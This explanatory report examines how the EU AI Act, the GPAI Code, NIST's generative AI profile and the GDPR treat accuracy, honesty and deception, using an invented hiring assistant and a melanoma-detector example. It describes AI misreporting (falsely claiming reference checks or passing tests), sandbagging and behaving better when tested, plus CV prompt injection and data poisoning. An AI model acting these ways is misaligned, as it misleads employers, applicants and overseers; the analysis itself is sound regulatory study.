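# How AI rules measure accuracy and where they deal with deception

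## What accuracy, honesty and deception mean, and which rules apply to whom

Accuracy is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does its job, and honesty is whether its statements match what it internally represents as true. A system can have either one without the other. Lawmakers and standards bodies in the European Union and the United States have written rules that touch on both, but the rules address accuracy more explicitly. Whether any of these rules applies to a system that deceives its users depends largely on what the system is for and how capable its model is.

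### The terms

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers "high-risk" systems, those in uses or product classes that the Act subjects to its strictest product requirements. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must design it for "an appropriate level of accuracy" and declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, does not define accuracy. So accuracy here means, in effect, how well a system performs the task it was designed for, by metrics its provider chooses and declares. The most familiar metric is statistical accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, but the provider of a recruitment tool could instead report how often the tool misses a qualified candidate.

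A model is honest when its statements match what it internally represents as true, whether or not that is true. Researchers cannot look up what a language model represents as true, so they infer it from indirect evidence, such as how the model answers the same question when nothing pushes it towards a false answer, or the log of the steps it took.

A model can therefore be honest and still be wrong, as when it repeats an incorrect date it learned in training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" for what most people call hallucination, which is false or erroneous content that a generative system presents with confidence. NIST's term describes only the output, so it applies whether or not the model had better information.

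Deception is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Some definitions add that the deceiver must intend this. A definition based only on effect is easier to test, because an evaluator can count how often people end up with a false belief. But it also covers systems that are just consistently wrong, and it seems odd to call those deceptive. Requiring intent excludes them, but there is no agreed method for showing that a model intends anything. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own definition of deception.

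Sandbagging and misreporting are two specific ways of giving a false picture. Sandbagging is when a model performs below its real ability on a test. A disappointing score can also come from poor elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full ability, and the score alone does not show which happened. Misreporting is giving a false account of what was done or found, such as when a model claims to have run a calculation it skipped or a company publishes a test result it never obtained.

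The table below sets accuracy against honesty. "Accurate" here describes a single answer, whereas Article 15 is about a system's performance over many.

| | Honest | Not honest |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A translation tool renders a contract clause correctly and flags the one legal term it has little evidence for. | Asked about a used car's accident history, a sales chatbot replies that the current owner has reported none, which is true, although the file it has just read records a crash under the previous owner. |
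| Inaccurate | A medical chatbot gives an outdated dose because its training data contained only the outdated dose. | A coding assistant reports that every test passed although its own log shows two failures. |

The car example shows a difficulty with the definition of honesty. The literal meaning of the chatbot's reply agrees with its file, but the message an ordinary buyer takes from the reply does not. A useful definition has to cover that message too, or a system could keep misleading people by choosing its true sentences carefully. A stranger case in the same cell is a model that asserts something it represents as false but that happens to be true. An accuracy test would score that answer as fully correct.

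### An invented hiring assistant

A single product can be accurate in one output and dishonest in another. In an invented example, a software company builds a hiring assistant on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms use as the basis for their own products. Employers feed applications into the assistant, which ranks the candidates correctly 92% of the time. It also writes the recruiter a short note on each candidate, saying that it checked their references, but it never checked any.

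Suppose an employer runs 1,000 candidates through the assistant. It places 920 of them correctly and 80 incorrectly, and it makes 1,000 false statements about references. Its declared accuracy is still 92%, because the metric counts only rankings. If the provider had also counted each statement about references as an output, accuracy would have been 46%, or 920 correct outputs out of 2,000. Both figures are calculated correctly, and they differ only because of which outputs the provider chose to count.

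The false sentence is misreporting by the model, whatever caused it. Whether it is also dishonest depends on facts the recruiter cannot see. The model may have written "references checked" because notes of this kind usually contain such a line, and nothing in the model registered that no check had taken place. That would be confabulation, and arguably an honest error. But if the log shows that the model looked for a way to contact referees, found none, and wrote the line anyway, the statement contradicts the model's own record and is dishonest.

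Both versions are deception under the definition by effect, because recruiters systematically end up believing something false. If the definition requires intent, the first version is not deception, and the second counts only with further evidence that the model wrote the line so that recruiters would believe it. Both versions do the same damage to an employer who hires someone with a made-up work history.

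If the software company keeps advertising reference checks after learning that the assistant checks nothing, both the company and the model are misreporting.

### Which rules bind whom

At least three organisations are involved in the invented assistant: the developer of the general-purpose model, the software company that turned it into a hiring product, and the employer. The AI Act calls the employer a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system. The Act gives these organisations different duties, and American rules divide the duties differently.

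| Rule | Whom it addresses | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The software company |
| Article 55 of the AI Act, with the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | The model's developer, if the model is capable enough |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Any of the three, by choice |
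| Frontier safety laws of US states | Large developers of the most capable models | The model's developer, if it is large enough |

Article 2 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place AI systems or models on the EU market, whether or not they are established in the EU.

The hiring assistant almost certainly counts as high-risk. The Act's Annex III lists recruitment among its sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The Act makes an exception for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the exception never covers systems that profile people, and a tool that scores individual applicants on their personal histories most likely does that. Under the Commission's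 draft guidelines on classification, having a human recruiter make the final decision would not by itself take the system out of the high-risk class.

A recital, or explanatory clause, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists what the high-risk requirements are meant to guard against: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The list is open-ended but does not mention deception. An assistant that makes the same false claim in every note would be hard to classify under "unpredictable model behaviour", because its behaviour is quite predictable.

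A different part of the Act governs the underlying model. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document its testing and evaluation results for the authorities, and to give firms that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it. The software company might learn from this information that the model tends to claim work it has not done. However, developers that release a model openly, with its parameters, don't have to provide either kind of documentation unless the model carries systemic risk.

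Systemic risk is a legal category for the most powerful general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines it as a risk specific to these models' high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of these models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces that duty and the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. A model's general tendency to deceive might be a systemic risk, but a single false line about references, as in the recruiter's problem, would hardly qualify by itself.

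Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard. Those who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, but codes of practice grant no such presumption, according to a recital of the European Union amendment.

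The software company could become the provider of the model itself by fine-tuning it (training it further) on recruitment data, but only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. So the company with the accuracy duty is usually not the company with the duty to test for systemic risk. Legal 500 describes a revised Article 25 in the amended Act that tries to connect the two by requiring written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of AI models, tools and components, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for a breach. If a single company made both the model and the assistant, only the Commission's AI Office could supervise the system, with some exceptions.

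The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. NIST's profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1 of July 2024, is voluntary guidance on managing risk. Binding law on the most capable models comes from the states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) mentions frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws are aimed at the developers of such models, so they would not cover the software company in the hiring case.

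The state laws still stood at the start of December 2026, but Congress may yet displace them. So far the attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would replace state duties on developers with federal ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that the other sponsor has not agreed to the changes.

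### When the duties apply

An EU law can be in force for years before a regulator can enforce a given duty in it. For that reason, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) uses "applicable" for such rules and avoids "in force". The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its high-risk requirements, including Article 15, were due to apply to Annex III uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028.

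According to the European Union amendment, the delay is due to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. Legal 500 still gave the same dates on 20 November 2026, when the Commission had not yet adopted its final guidelines on classification. The requirements for products may still change, because by August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and in those cases it may limit requirements from Articles 9 to 15.

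The rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them through requests for information, access to models, recalls and fines. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. So at the end of 2026 the developer of the model behind the hiring assistant already answers to a regulator, while the software company has no enforceable Article 15 duty. The company must still make sure that people who interact directly with the assistant know they are dealing with an AI system, under transparency rules that also began to apply in August 2026. This duty does not cover whether the assistant is truthful about what it has done.

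The software company might escape Article 15 permanently. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The same applies to later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was sold in time. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported on the plan before its adoption and quoted Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act. Caroli said that a hiring system, for example, that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and warned that it rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early.

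It is hard to say how much protection this gives in practice. Software of this kind changes often, and replacing the underlying model may well be a significant change to the design, though the relevant recital does not define the threshold. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

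## Declaring an accuracy level under Article 15 of the EU AI Act

From December 2027 at the earliest, a company that puts a high-risk AI system on the EU market will have to tell its customers how accurate the system is. The AI Act lets the company choose the metric, run the tests and decide what score is good enough. In most cases the company also assesses its own compliance.

### What the article and its companion texts require

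Article 15 has five paragraphs, which the European Commission reproduces in full. Paragraph 1 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Robustness here roughly means that the system keeps working when something goes wrong.

Paragraph 2 tasks the Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities (the offices responsible for weights and measures). In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found it unclear whether any such benchmarks were being developed.

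The duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics is in paragraph 3, and it is one sentence long.

Paragraph 4 covers robustness, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs come back as inputs and make the bias worse.

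Paragraph 5 requires a system to withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves, for instance by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to make it fail.

Three other parts of the Act add detail. The first, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, is a recital that ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. It also urges providers to explain performance to deployers in a way that is "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". This is the closest the accuracy provisions come to mentioning honesty, and it concerns what the company tells its customers, not what the system tells anyone. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

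Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy that the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might change it. Annex IV lists what goes into the technical documentation, a separate and longer file that the provider keeps to demonstrate compliance. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues summarise it, the provider must list its metrics in this file, justify them for the system, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people. A deployer who has only the instructions may therefore see a percentage without the reasons for choosing that metric.

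### Accuracy as performance of the task

In machine learning, "accuracy" normally means statistical accuracy. If Article 15 used the word in that sense, it would push every provider towards a metric that is often poor. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) raised this objection in early 2022, while the Act was still a proposal. It gave the example of a cancer diagnosis system, which could have high statistical accuracy and still miss a fatal number of cases.

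The Commission dealt with the problem in its instructions to CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write the technical standards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as the capability of a system "to perform the task for which it has been designed". It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which it describes as one of several metrics. Providers must select, declare, measure and validate their metrics with the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in mind.

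The definition applies only "for the purpose of these specifications", so a court could in principle read Article 15 differently. But the definition fits the recital's reference to intended purpose, and the alternative would be strange because a system that translates contracts or steers a machine does not always produce predictions that someone can count as right or wrong.

This broad meaning also matters for honesty, because performing the task can include giving a true account of the system's own work, if that is part of what the system is for. The accuracy of a tool that inspects lifts and writes inspection reports would surely depend on whether it had carried out the inspections it reported.

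### The standard that should supply the method

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, but none exists yet for accuracy. The Commission first requested one in 2023. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, and a 2025 request set a new deadline of 31 August 2025 for standards in ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity listed separately.

For some time, the accuracy standard was planned as prEN 18229-2, the second part of an "AI trustworthiness framework" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still describe it that way, and expected it to cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. That plan has changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government portal for standards, lists prEN 18229-2 in July 2026 under the title "Transparency"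 and includes no part on accuracy. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for the same draft from the German standards body DIN, keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" but has an abstract about transparency. It dates the German edition of the draft January 2027.

Accuracy has moved to a new Part 4, prEN 18229-4, and robustness to a Part 5. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project, almost a year after the deadline for finishing it, and its August entry showed no draft. According to its short abstract, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. The abstract contains no metrics or thresholds.

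That leaves sixteen months between the start of the project and when the first providers need the standard. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up delayed AI standards by skipping the final formal vote whenever the public consultation has a positive outcome, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then leave comments from that consultation for the next version of the standard. It is uncertain whether this exceptional measure covers a part that started in August 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it.

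More specialised standards may also arrive, as the Luxembourg sheet lists a European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems and an international one on language processing. None of these is likely to settle what counts as accurate enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that European standards bodies tend to avoid hard questions of value, and that researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates across fields. They expect a procedural standard that would require providers to justify their accuracy threshold without specifying what it should be.

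### The four choices behind a declared figure

The Maastricht and Tübingen study divides the provider's work into four choices: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to test on, and what score to accept. The researchers call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical step that also involves a judgement about which errors matter. Their running example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

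The study begins with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 people have melanoma. A program that answers "no" to everyone is right about the 99,800 healthy people, so its statistical accuracy is 99.8%, but it finds no cancer. In the press headline that the study cites for the app, the 99.8% refers to "ruling out cancer", which may be a different metric, the share of negative answers that are correct. The program that always answers "no" also scores 99.8% on that metric.

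A working detector, A, might have a recall of 90% (the share of melanomas it finds) and a specificity of 95% (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). It finds 180 of the 200 melanomas but raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy people, or 4,990 of them. It classifies 180 + 94,810 = 94,990 people correctly, so its statistical accuracy is 94.99%, nearly five percentage points lower than the useless program's.

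A second invented detector, B, is more cautious about raising an alarm. It has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Always "no" | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 200 | 0 | 180 | 140 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 | 998 |
| Statistical accuracy | 99.80% | 94.99% | 98.94% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are real) | no alarms | 3.5% | 12.3% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of recall and specificity) | 50% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
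| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 0% | 6.7% | 20.9% |

**The choice of metric** determines which system scores best, although every figure in the lower half of the table is correct. The program that never finds anything scores highest on statistical accuracy, A on balanced accuracy, and B on F1. The provider has to justify its metric in the technical documentation, but neither the Act nor any current standard specifies which metric to use or what counts as a good justification.

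Statistical accuracy is misleading here because it gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. One remedy is to count each missed melanoma as U false alarms, where somebody has to choose U. The weighted total of errors is then 200U for the program that always answers "no", 20U + 4,990 for detector A and 60U + 998 for detector B. The program that always answers "no" has the lowest total if U is below about 7, B has the lowest between about 7 and 100, and A has the lowest above that. So a provider that sells A is in effect claiming that missing one melanoma is at least as bad as sending a hundred healthy people for an unnecessary examination, which may well be right. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using such a factor assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists reject.

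A provider can report recall and precision separately or merge them into one score, usually the F-score, which has a setting, β, that can give more weight to recall. According to the study, the effect of β is not linear, and it can be counterintuitive. With β at 2, a common choice for favouring recall, detector B still scores 36% to detector A's 15%, even though A has the higher recall. A scores higher only when β exceeds about 8. A regulator who saw only the final score would have trouble working out the value judgement behind it.

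The study recommends reporting each metric separately, which makes the trade-off visible. The Act already requires separate figures for different groups of people, but it does not explicitly prohibit merging metrics.

**The test data.** The same detector can produce very different figures on different data. Suppose the provider tests A on a collection of images in which half show melanoma, because this requires far fewer images. Recall and specificity stay the same, but precision is 95%, compared with 3.5% in the general population. A clinic that relied on the 95% figure would expect nearly every alarm to be real, but about 29 in 30 would be false.

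The test data also have to represent the people on whom deployers will use the system. Developers usually try to ensure this with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis the same in each portion of the data. The groups soon become tiny when developers combine several characteristics. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and five age bands make 40 combinations, so 200 melanomas would leave an average of five in each. If a system misses one of five, its recall in that group is 80%, and if it misses two, 60%. Developers can match the proportions for each characteristic separately and still get the combinations wrong, which may hide a weakness in, say, older Black women. Less obviously, images from the same patient can end up in both the training data and the test data unless the developer splits the data by patient.

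A careful provider would also report how uncertain its figure is. It can estimate this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets from the same data and seeing how much the score varies. With 200 melanomas in the test set, a measured recall of 90% is compatible with a true recall between about 86% and 94%.

Finally, someone must set the threshold at which the score is good enough. Human performance is a starting point, but it is not clear whether the system should match an average dermatologist or the best one. The threshold also depends on the system's job. According to the study, a system that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up of high-risk patients should do better than dermatologists. A system that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate and still useful. If the system does something that nobody did before, there is no human baseline,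 and the provider has to decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

Measurement uncertainty makes the decision harder. If the hospital wants a recall of at least 88%, the measured 90% passes, but the lower end of the range does not. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying which figure to use.

### Whether Article 15 could reach a deceptive system

None of these four choices involves honesty unless the provider decides to test for it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the law scholars Li, Yi and Chen argue that a high score can even hide deception. A model that conceals its abilities or only pretends to comply may still give fluent, factually plausible answers and so do well on a benchmark that checks one answer at a time. Their evidence, a few reports about earlier models that include a simulated robotics experiment with DeepSeek R1, is too limited to show how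 common such behaviour is. But their point about benchmarks does not depend on how common it is, because a test that scores only final answers cannot detect a false account of how the system reached them.

Some of Article 15's wording might still apply to deception. Paragraph 4 covers "inconsistencies" within a system, and a note that contradicts the system's own log is an inconsistency. The same paragraph mentions interaction with people, which could bring in sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. However, resilience to errors normally means that a system keeps working despite them, and a system that lies without crashing meets that definition.

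Paragraph 5 covers deception only when an unauthorised third party causes it. For example, the provider should have measures to prevent or detect an attacker corrupting the training data so that a model hides certain findings. Paragraph 5 does not apply if the provider's own training produced the same behaviour.

The words "perform consistently" in paragraph 1 are the most promising basis for applying Article 15 to a system that recognises tests and does better in them than in real use. For example, a hypothetical system might place 92% of candidates correctly in tests but only 80% in real use, so an employer with 1,000 candidates would get 200 wrong placements instead of the expected 80. Testing and use are both stages of the lifecycle, so on this reading the provider has breached paragraph 1, and a regulator needs to prove only the gap in accuracy, not that the model intended it. Article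 13 supports this reading because a provider that knew about the gap would have to disclose it as a circumstance that affects accuracy.

It is open to several objections. The duty is to perform consistently "in those respects", meaning accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so it does not cover changes in behaviour that leave all three unaffected. The phrase "throughout their lifecycle" also more naturally suggests gradual decline, such as a system that gets worse as real-world conditions diverge from its training data. Finally, the expected level depends on the state of the art, which the Commission's request defines as accepted good practice. That does not necessarily include experimental research, and a provider could argue that methods for detecting whether a model recognises tests are not yet accepted good practice.

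Article 15's wording fits sandbagging especially badly. A model that performs worse in tests than in use is inconsistent, but the employer gets a better system than the provider declared. Fining the provider for that under an accuracy rule would be odd, even if the hidden ability is worrying for other reasons.

The reading is most convincing when accuracy falls after testing, but in that case it hardly matters whether the model deceived anyone. Unrepresentative test data can produce the same 12-point gap, and the provider would be just as responsible. The requirement to "perform consistently" does not help with a system that keeps its declared accuracy while lying about something else, because a system that tells the same lie every time is consistent. No court has ruled on any of this, and the article does not yet apply.

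Detection would be difficult in any case. Deployers must monitor the systems they use, but an employer sees only how the people it hired perform and rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

### The hiring assistant under Article 15

The provider of the invented hiring assistant would face the same four choices as the maker of a melanoma detector. The assistant could be 92% accurate and still miss most of the suitable applicants. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants suited the job, it could overlook 40 of them, wrongly promote 40 others and still place 920 people correctly. Its recall would be 20%. The test data would also be harder to label, because no test can identify a good employee the way a biopsy can confirm melanoma. The provider would probably compare the rankings with recruiters' past decisions, and the assistant would then score well by repeating the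 recruiters' mistakes.

Whether Article 15 covers the false notes about references depends on what the assistant is for. Article 3 defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. So if the company advertises reference checks, checking references is part of the task. The assistant does that part correctly for none of the 1,000 candidates, and no provider could defend 0% as an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 15 would therefore cover the false notes, but as a failure to perform the task. It would treat an assistant that confabulated the line the same as one that wrote it after reading in its log that it had contacted nobody.

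The company could avoid this result by describing the product only as a ranking tool and no longer advertising reference checks. The notes would then be a by-product, and the company could keep declaring 92% accuracy while the assistant went on writing the same sentence. A regulator could reasonably reply that recruiters will obviously rely on the notes and that the provider's risk management should cover the risks they create. But that argument relies more on other articles of the Act than on the accuracy level.

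A more exact metric would help. Li and colleagues mention a report for the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates EU privacy regulators, which separates the accuracy of an AI agent's final result from the accuracy of each step. Under the per-step measure, the assistant would fail wherever it wrote in its note that it had made a check but its log contained no record of one. Article 15 doesn't prevent a provider from declaring a per-step figure, but it doesn't clearly require one.

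Paragraph 5 would apply if an applicant hid white text in a CV telling the assistant to put that candidate first. The hidden text is an input designed to make the model go wrong, so the provider should have taken measures against it. The Act is less explicit about protecting the employer from deception by the assistant itself.

### Chatbots outside the high-risk class

Article 15 does not apply to a general chatbot that answers questions about tax, history or a sore knee, unless its provider puts it on the market for a high-risk use. Otherwise, the provider does not have to declare an accuracy level, however often the chatbot is wrong. The 2026 amendment may also have slightly narrowed the group of systems that Article 15 covers. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, but according to a recital of the amendment (on EUR-Lex), the term "safety component"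 should be limited to systems that could harm people's health and safety or damage property.

Li and colleagues argue that this is backwards, because the law enforces accuracy where there is already oversight but not where misleading answers may do the most damage, such as when teachers, clinicians and small businesses use a chatbot for serious work that nobody else checks. They think warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" do more to protect the company from liability than to help a user judge a particular answer.

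Two details in the paper's argument need correcting. The paper limits Article 15 to the uses listed in Annex III, but the article also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The paper also counts evaluating CVs as an unregulated use, although Annex III lists recruitment. A better example would be a manager who pastes CVs into a general chatbot that its provider never intended for hiring.

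Article 15 might not work if lawmakers extended it unchanged to every chatbot. Accuracy means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, and a general chatbot has no single task. Its provider could declare a score on school exams, medical questions or legal summaries, but a user could learn little from any of these scores about how accurate the next answer would be.

Li and colleagues think that greater accuracy alone would not solve the problem. Their main thesis is an "accuracy paradox", in which people trust a system more readily the more reliable it appears, even when it is wrong or steers them with answers that are not strictly false. They would prefer systems that express uncertainty, decline to answer when they should, and let users see where claims come from. The paradox is plausible, but its size has to be measured. If a chatbot's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, users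 would have to become ten times as likely to act on an error for the total number of harmful mistakes to stay the same.

### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own accuracy rule, which applies to chatbots whether or not they are high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and Article 16 gives people the right to have wrong data about themselves corrected. Accuracy here means that information about an identifiable person is correct, regardless of how well the system performs its task, so a single false sentence about someone can breach the rule.

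A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him, and it produced a false story that he had murdered his children. The privacy group noyb took up his case. Article 15 would not help him even if it already applied, because a general chatbot is not high-risk and one false answer would barely change an average accuracy score. Under the GDPR, a single false statement about a person can itself be a violation.

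Regulators have begun to apply the principle to generative AI. Li and colleagues describe guidance in which Sweden's data protection authority presents the principle as a practical tool against hallucination, with measures such as confidence thresholds, human review and letting a model look up documents before it answers. The British regulator has consulted on how the principle applies to a model's outputs as well as its training data.

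But the GDPR was written with records in mind, such as a customer database where someone can find the wrong entry and change it. A language model has no such entry. It generates each answer anew, and the wording of the question affects the result, so a false story may disappear in one conversation and return in the next. Correcting the training data doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can combine true facts into a false statement.

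The rule also covers only personal data. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The false statement was about the airline's policy rather than the passenger, so a data accuracy rule would probably not have covered it. A Canadian tribunal still held the airline liable in 2024 for negligent misrepresentation, which is part of ordinary private law and requires no special rule about AI.

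In the hiring case, the GDPR may do more than Article 15, and it already applies. "References checked" is false and arguably personal data about the applicant, so an applicant who learned of the note could ask for a correction, regardless of the system's risk class or the provider's choice of metric. As with Article 15, however, it makes no difference whether the assistant misled anyone knowingly. The rule is also easy to satisfy with careful wording. If the assistant wrote "no referee has raised any concerns", the sentence would be true because it never contacted a referee, but it would mislead the recruiter just as badly.

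## Managing confabulation under the NIST generative AI profile

Where Article 15 applies, it treats a false statement as poor performance. The NIST generative AI profile lists false output as a risk in its own right, and an organisation can apply the profile to any generative system, including the general chatbots that Article 15 does not cover. But the profile is voluntary, and its category for false output does not distinguish error from deception.

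### What NIST means by confabulation

The profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), adapts the general framework of January 2023 to generative AI and shares the first part of that framework's title. It covers twelve risks, from help with biological weapons to energy use. One is confabulation, which NIST defines as confident false content by which "users may be misled or deceived".

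NIST's longer description of confabulation also includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. A summary of a patient's records that mentions a drug not in those records is therefore a confabulation, even if the drug would be a sensible choice. NIST gives a similar example, in which a false summary leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

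The false content can also be an invented citation or a series of logical steps that supposedly explains how the system reached its answer. If the steps don't match what the system did, its account of its own work is false. NIST groups this with all other false content, but warns that such explanations can make people trust the system too much.

NIST calls confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed" because these models produce output that approximates the statistical distribution of their training data. A language model does this by predicting the next word or piece of a word. The likely continuation is often true because the training data contain the right answer many times. But if many documents share a form and differ in their facts, the model can learn the form and get the fact wrong, as the hiring assistant may have done with its line about references.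 NIST considers confabulation particularly relevant to long, open-ended answers and to subjects that need expertise or context.

This explanation accounts well for why a model writes plausible falsehoods, but less well for why it sounds confident, because developers train models further after the prediction stage and could in principle teach them to admit doubt.

NIST uses "confabulation" as its main term instead of "hallucination" or "fabrication". A footnote mentions commenters who object that those words attribute human characteristics to AI, which NIST counts as a risk in itself. The draft of April 2024, published three months before the final version, put the objection more explicitly, saying that some people thought the words "imply consciousness and intentional deceit". "Confabulation" is a human term too, as neurologists use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false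 memories and believe them. The term suits ordinary errors by a model, but it is poorly suited to cases where the model had the correct information and wrote something else.

### Whom the profile describes as deceiving

NIST's definition of confabulation mentions deception only as an effect on users. NIST also warns that a language model could falsely claim to be human, "potentially deceiving humans". This passage also concerns the effect on people and doesn't attribute any aim to the model. NIST describes how and to what extent language models can deceive people as "emerging areas of study".

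NIST addresses intent in a different category, information integrity. It takes its definition from a 2022 White House research roadmap. Under that definition, high-integrity information distinguishes fact from opinion and inference, acknowledges uncertainty and "is transparent about its level of vetting". This is close to a description of an honest statement. A note claiming a reference check that nobody made would fail the last condition.

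However, the category is mostly about how generative AI helps people spread false content. NIST divides that content into misinformation, which spreads unintentionally and may start as a confabulation, and disinformation, where "an actor has the explicit intent to deceive or cause harm to others". The "actor" is probably a person or organisation rather than a program, since the April draft had "the user" instead and the final profile defines "AI actors" as organisations and individuals.

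The profile therefore treats a model's false statement as an error and a deliberate falsehood as the work of a person using the model. NIST suggests that the twelve risks could be grouped in a similar way, with confabulation under technical malfunction and information integrity under misuse by humans. A model that misleads people without being asked to would fit poorly in either group.

The April draft did cover such a model. Its category for interactions between people and AI included "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", and it described an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs and standard safety techniques then failed to correct it. NIST removed both passages from the final version and didn't explain the change there, though it did say that the profile leaves out speculative risks from future systems. The final reference list still contains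 two papers on deception by AI, including one reporting that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure, but the main text doesn't discuss either paper.

### The eighteen actions for confabulation

NIST sorts its suggested actions by the four functions of the general framework. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, Map covers its work to understand a system's context and risks, Measure covers its tests, and Manage covers how it responds to the results. Each action has an identifier and one or more tags for the risks it addresses. MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third action under subcategory 2.5 of Measure.

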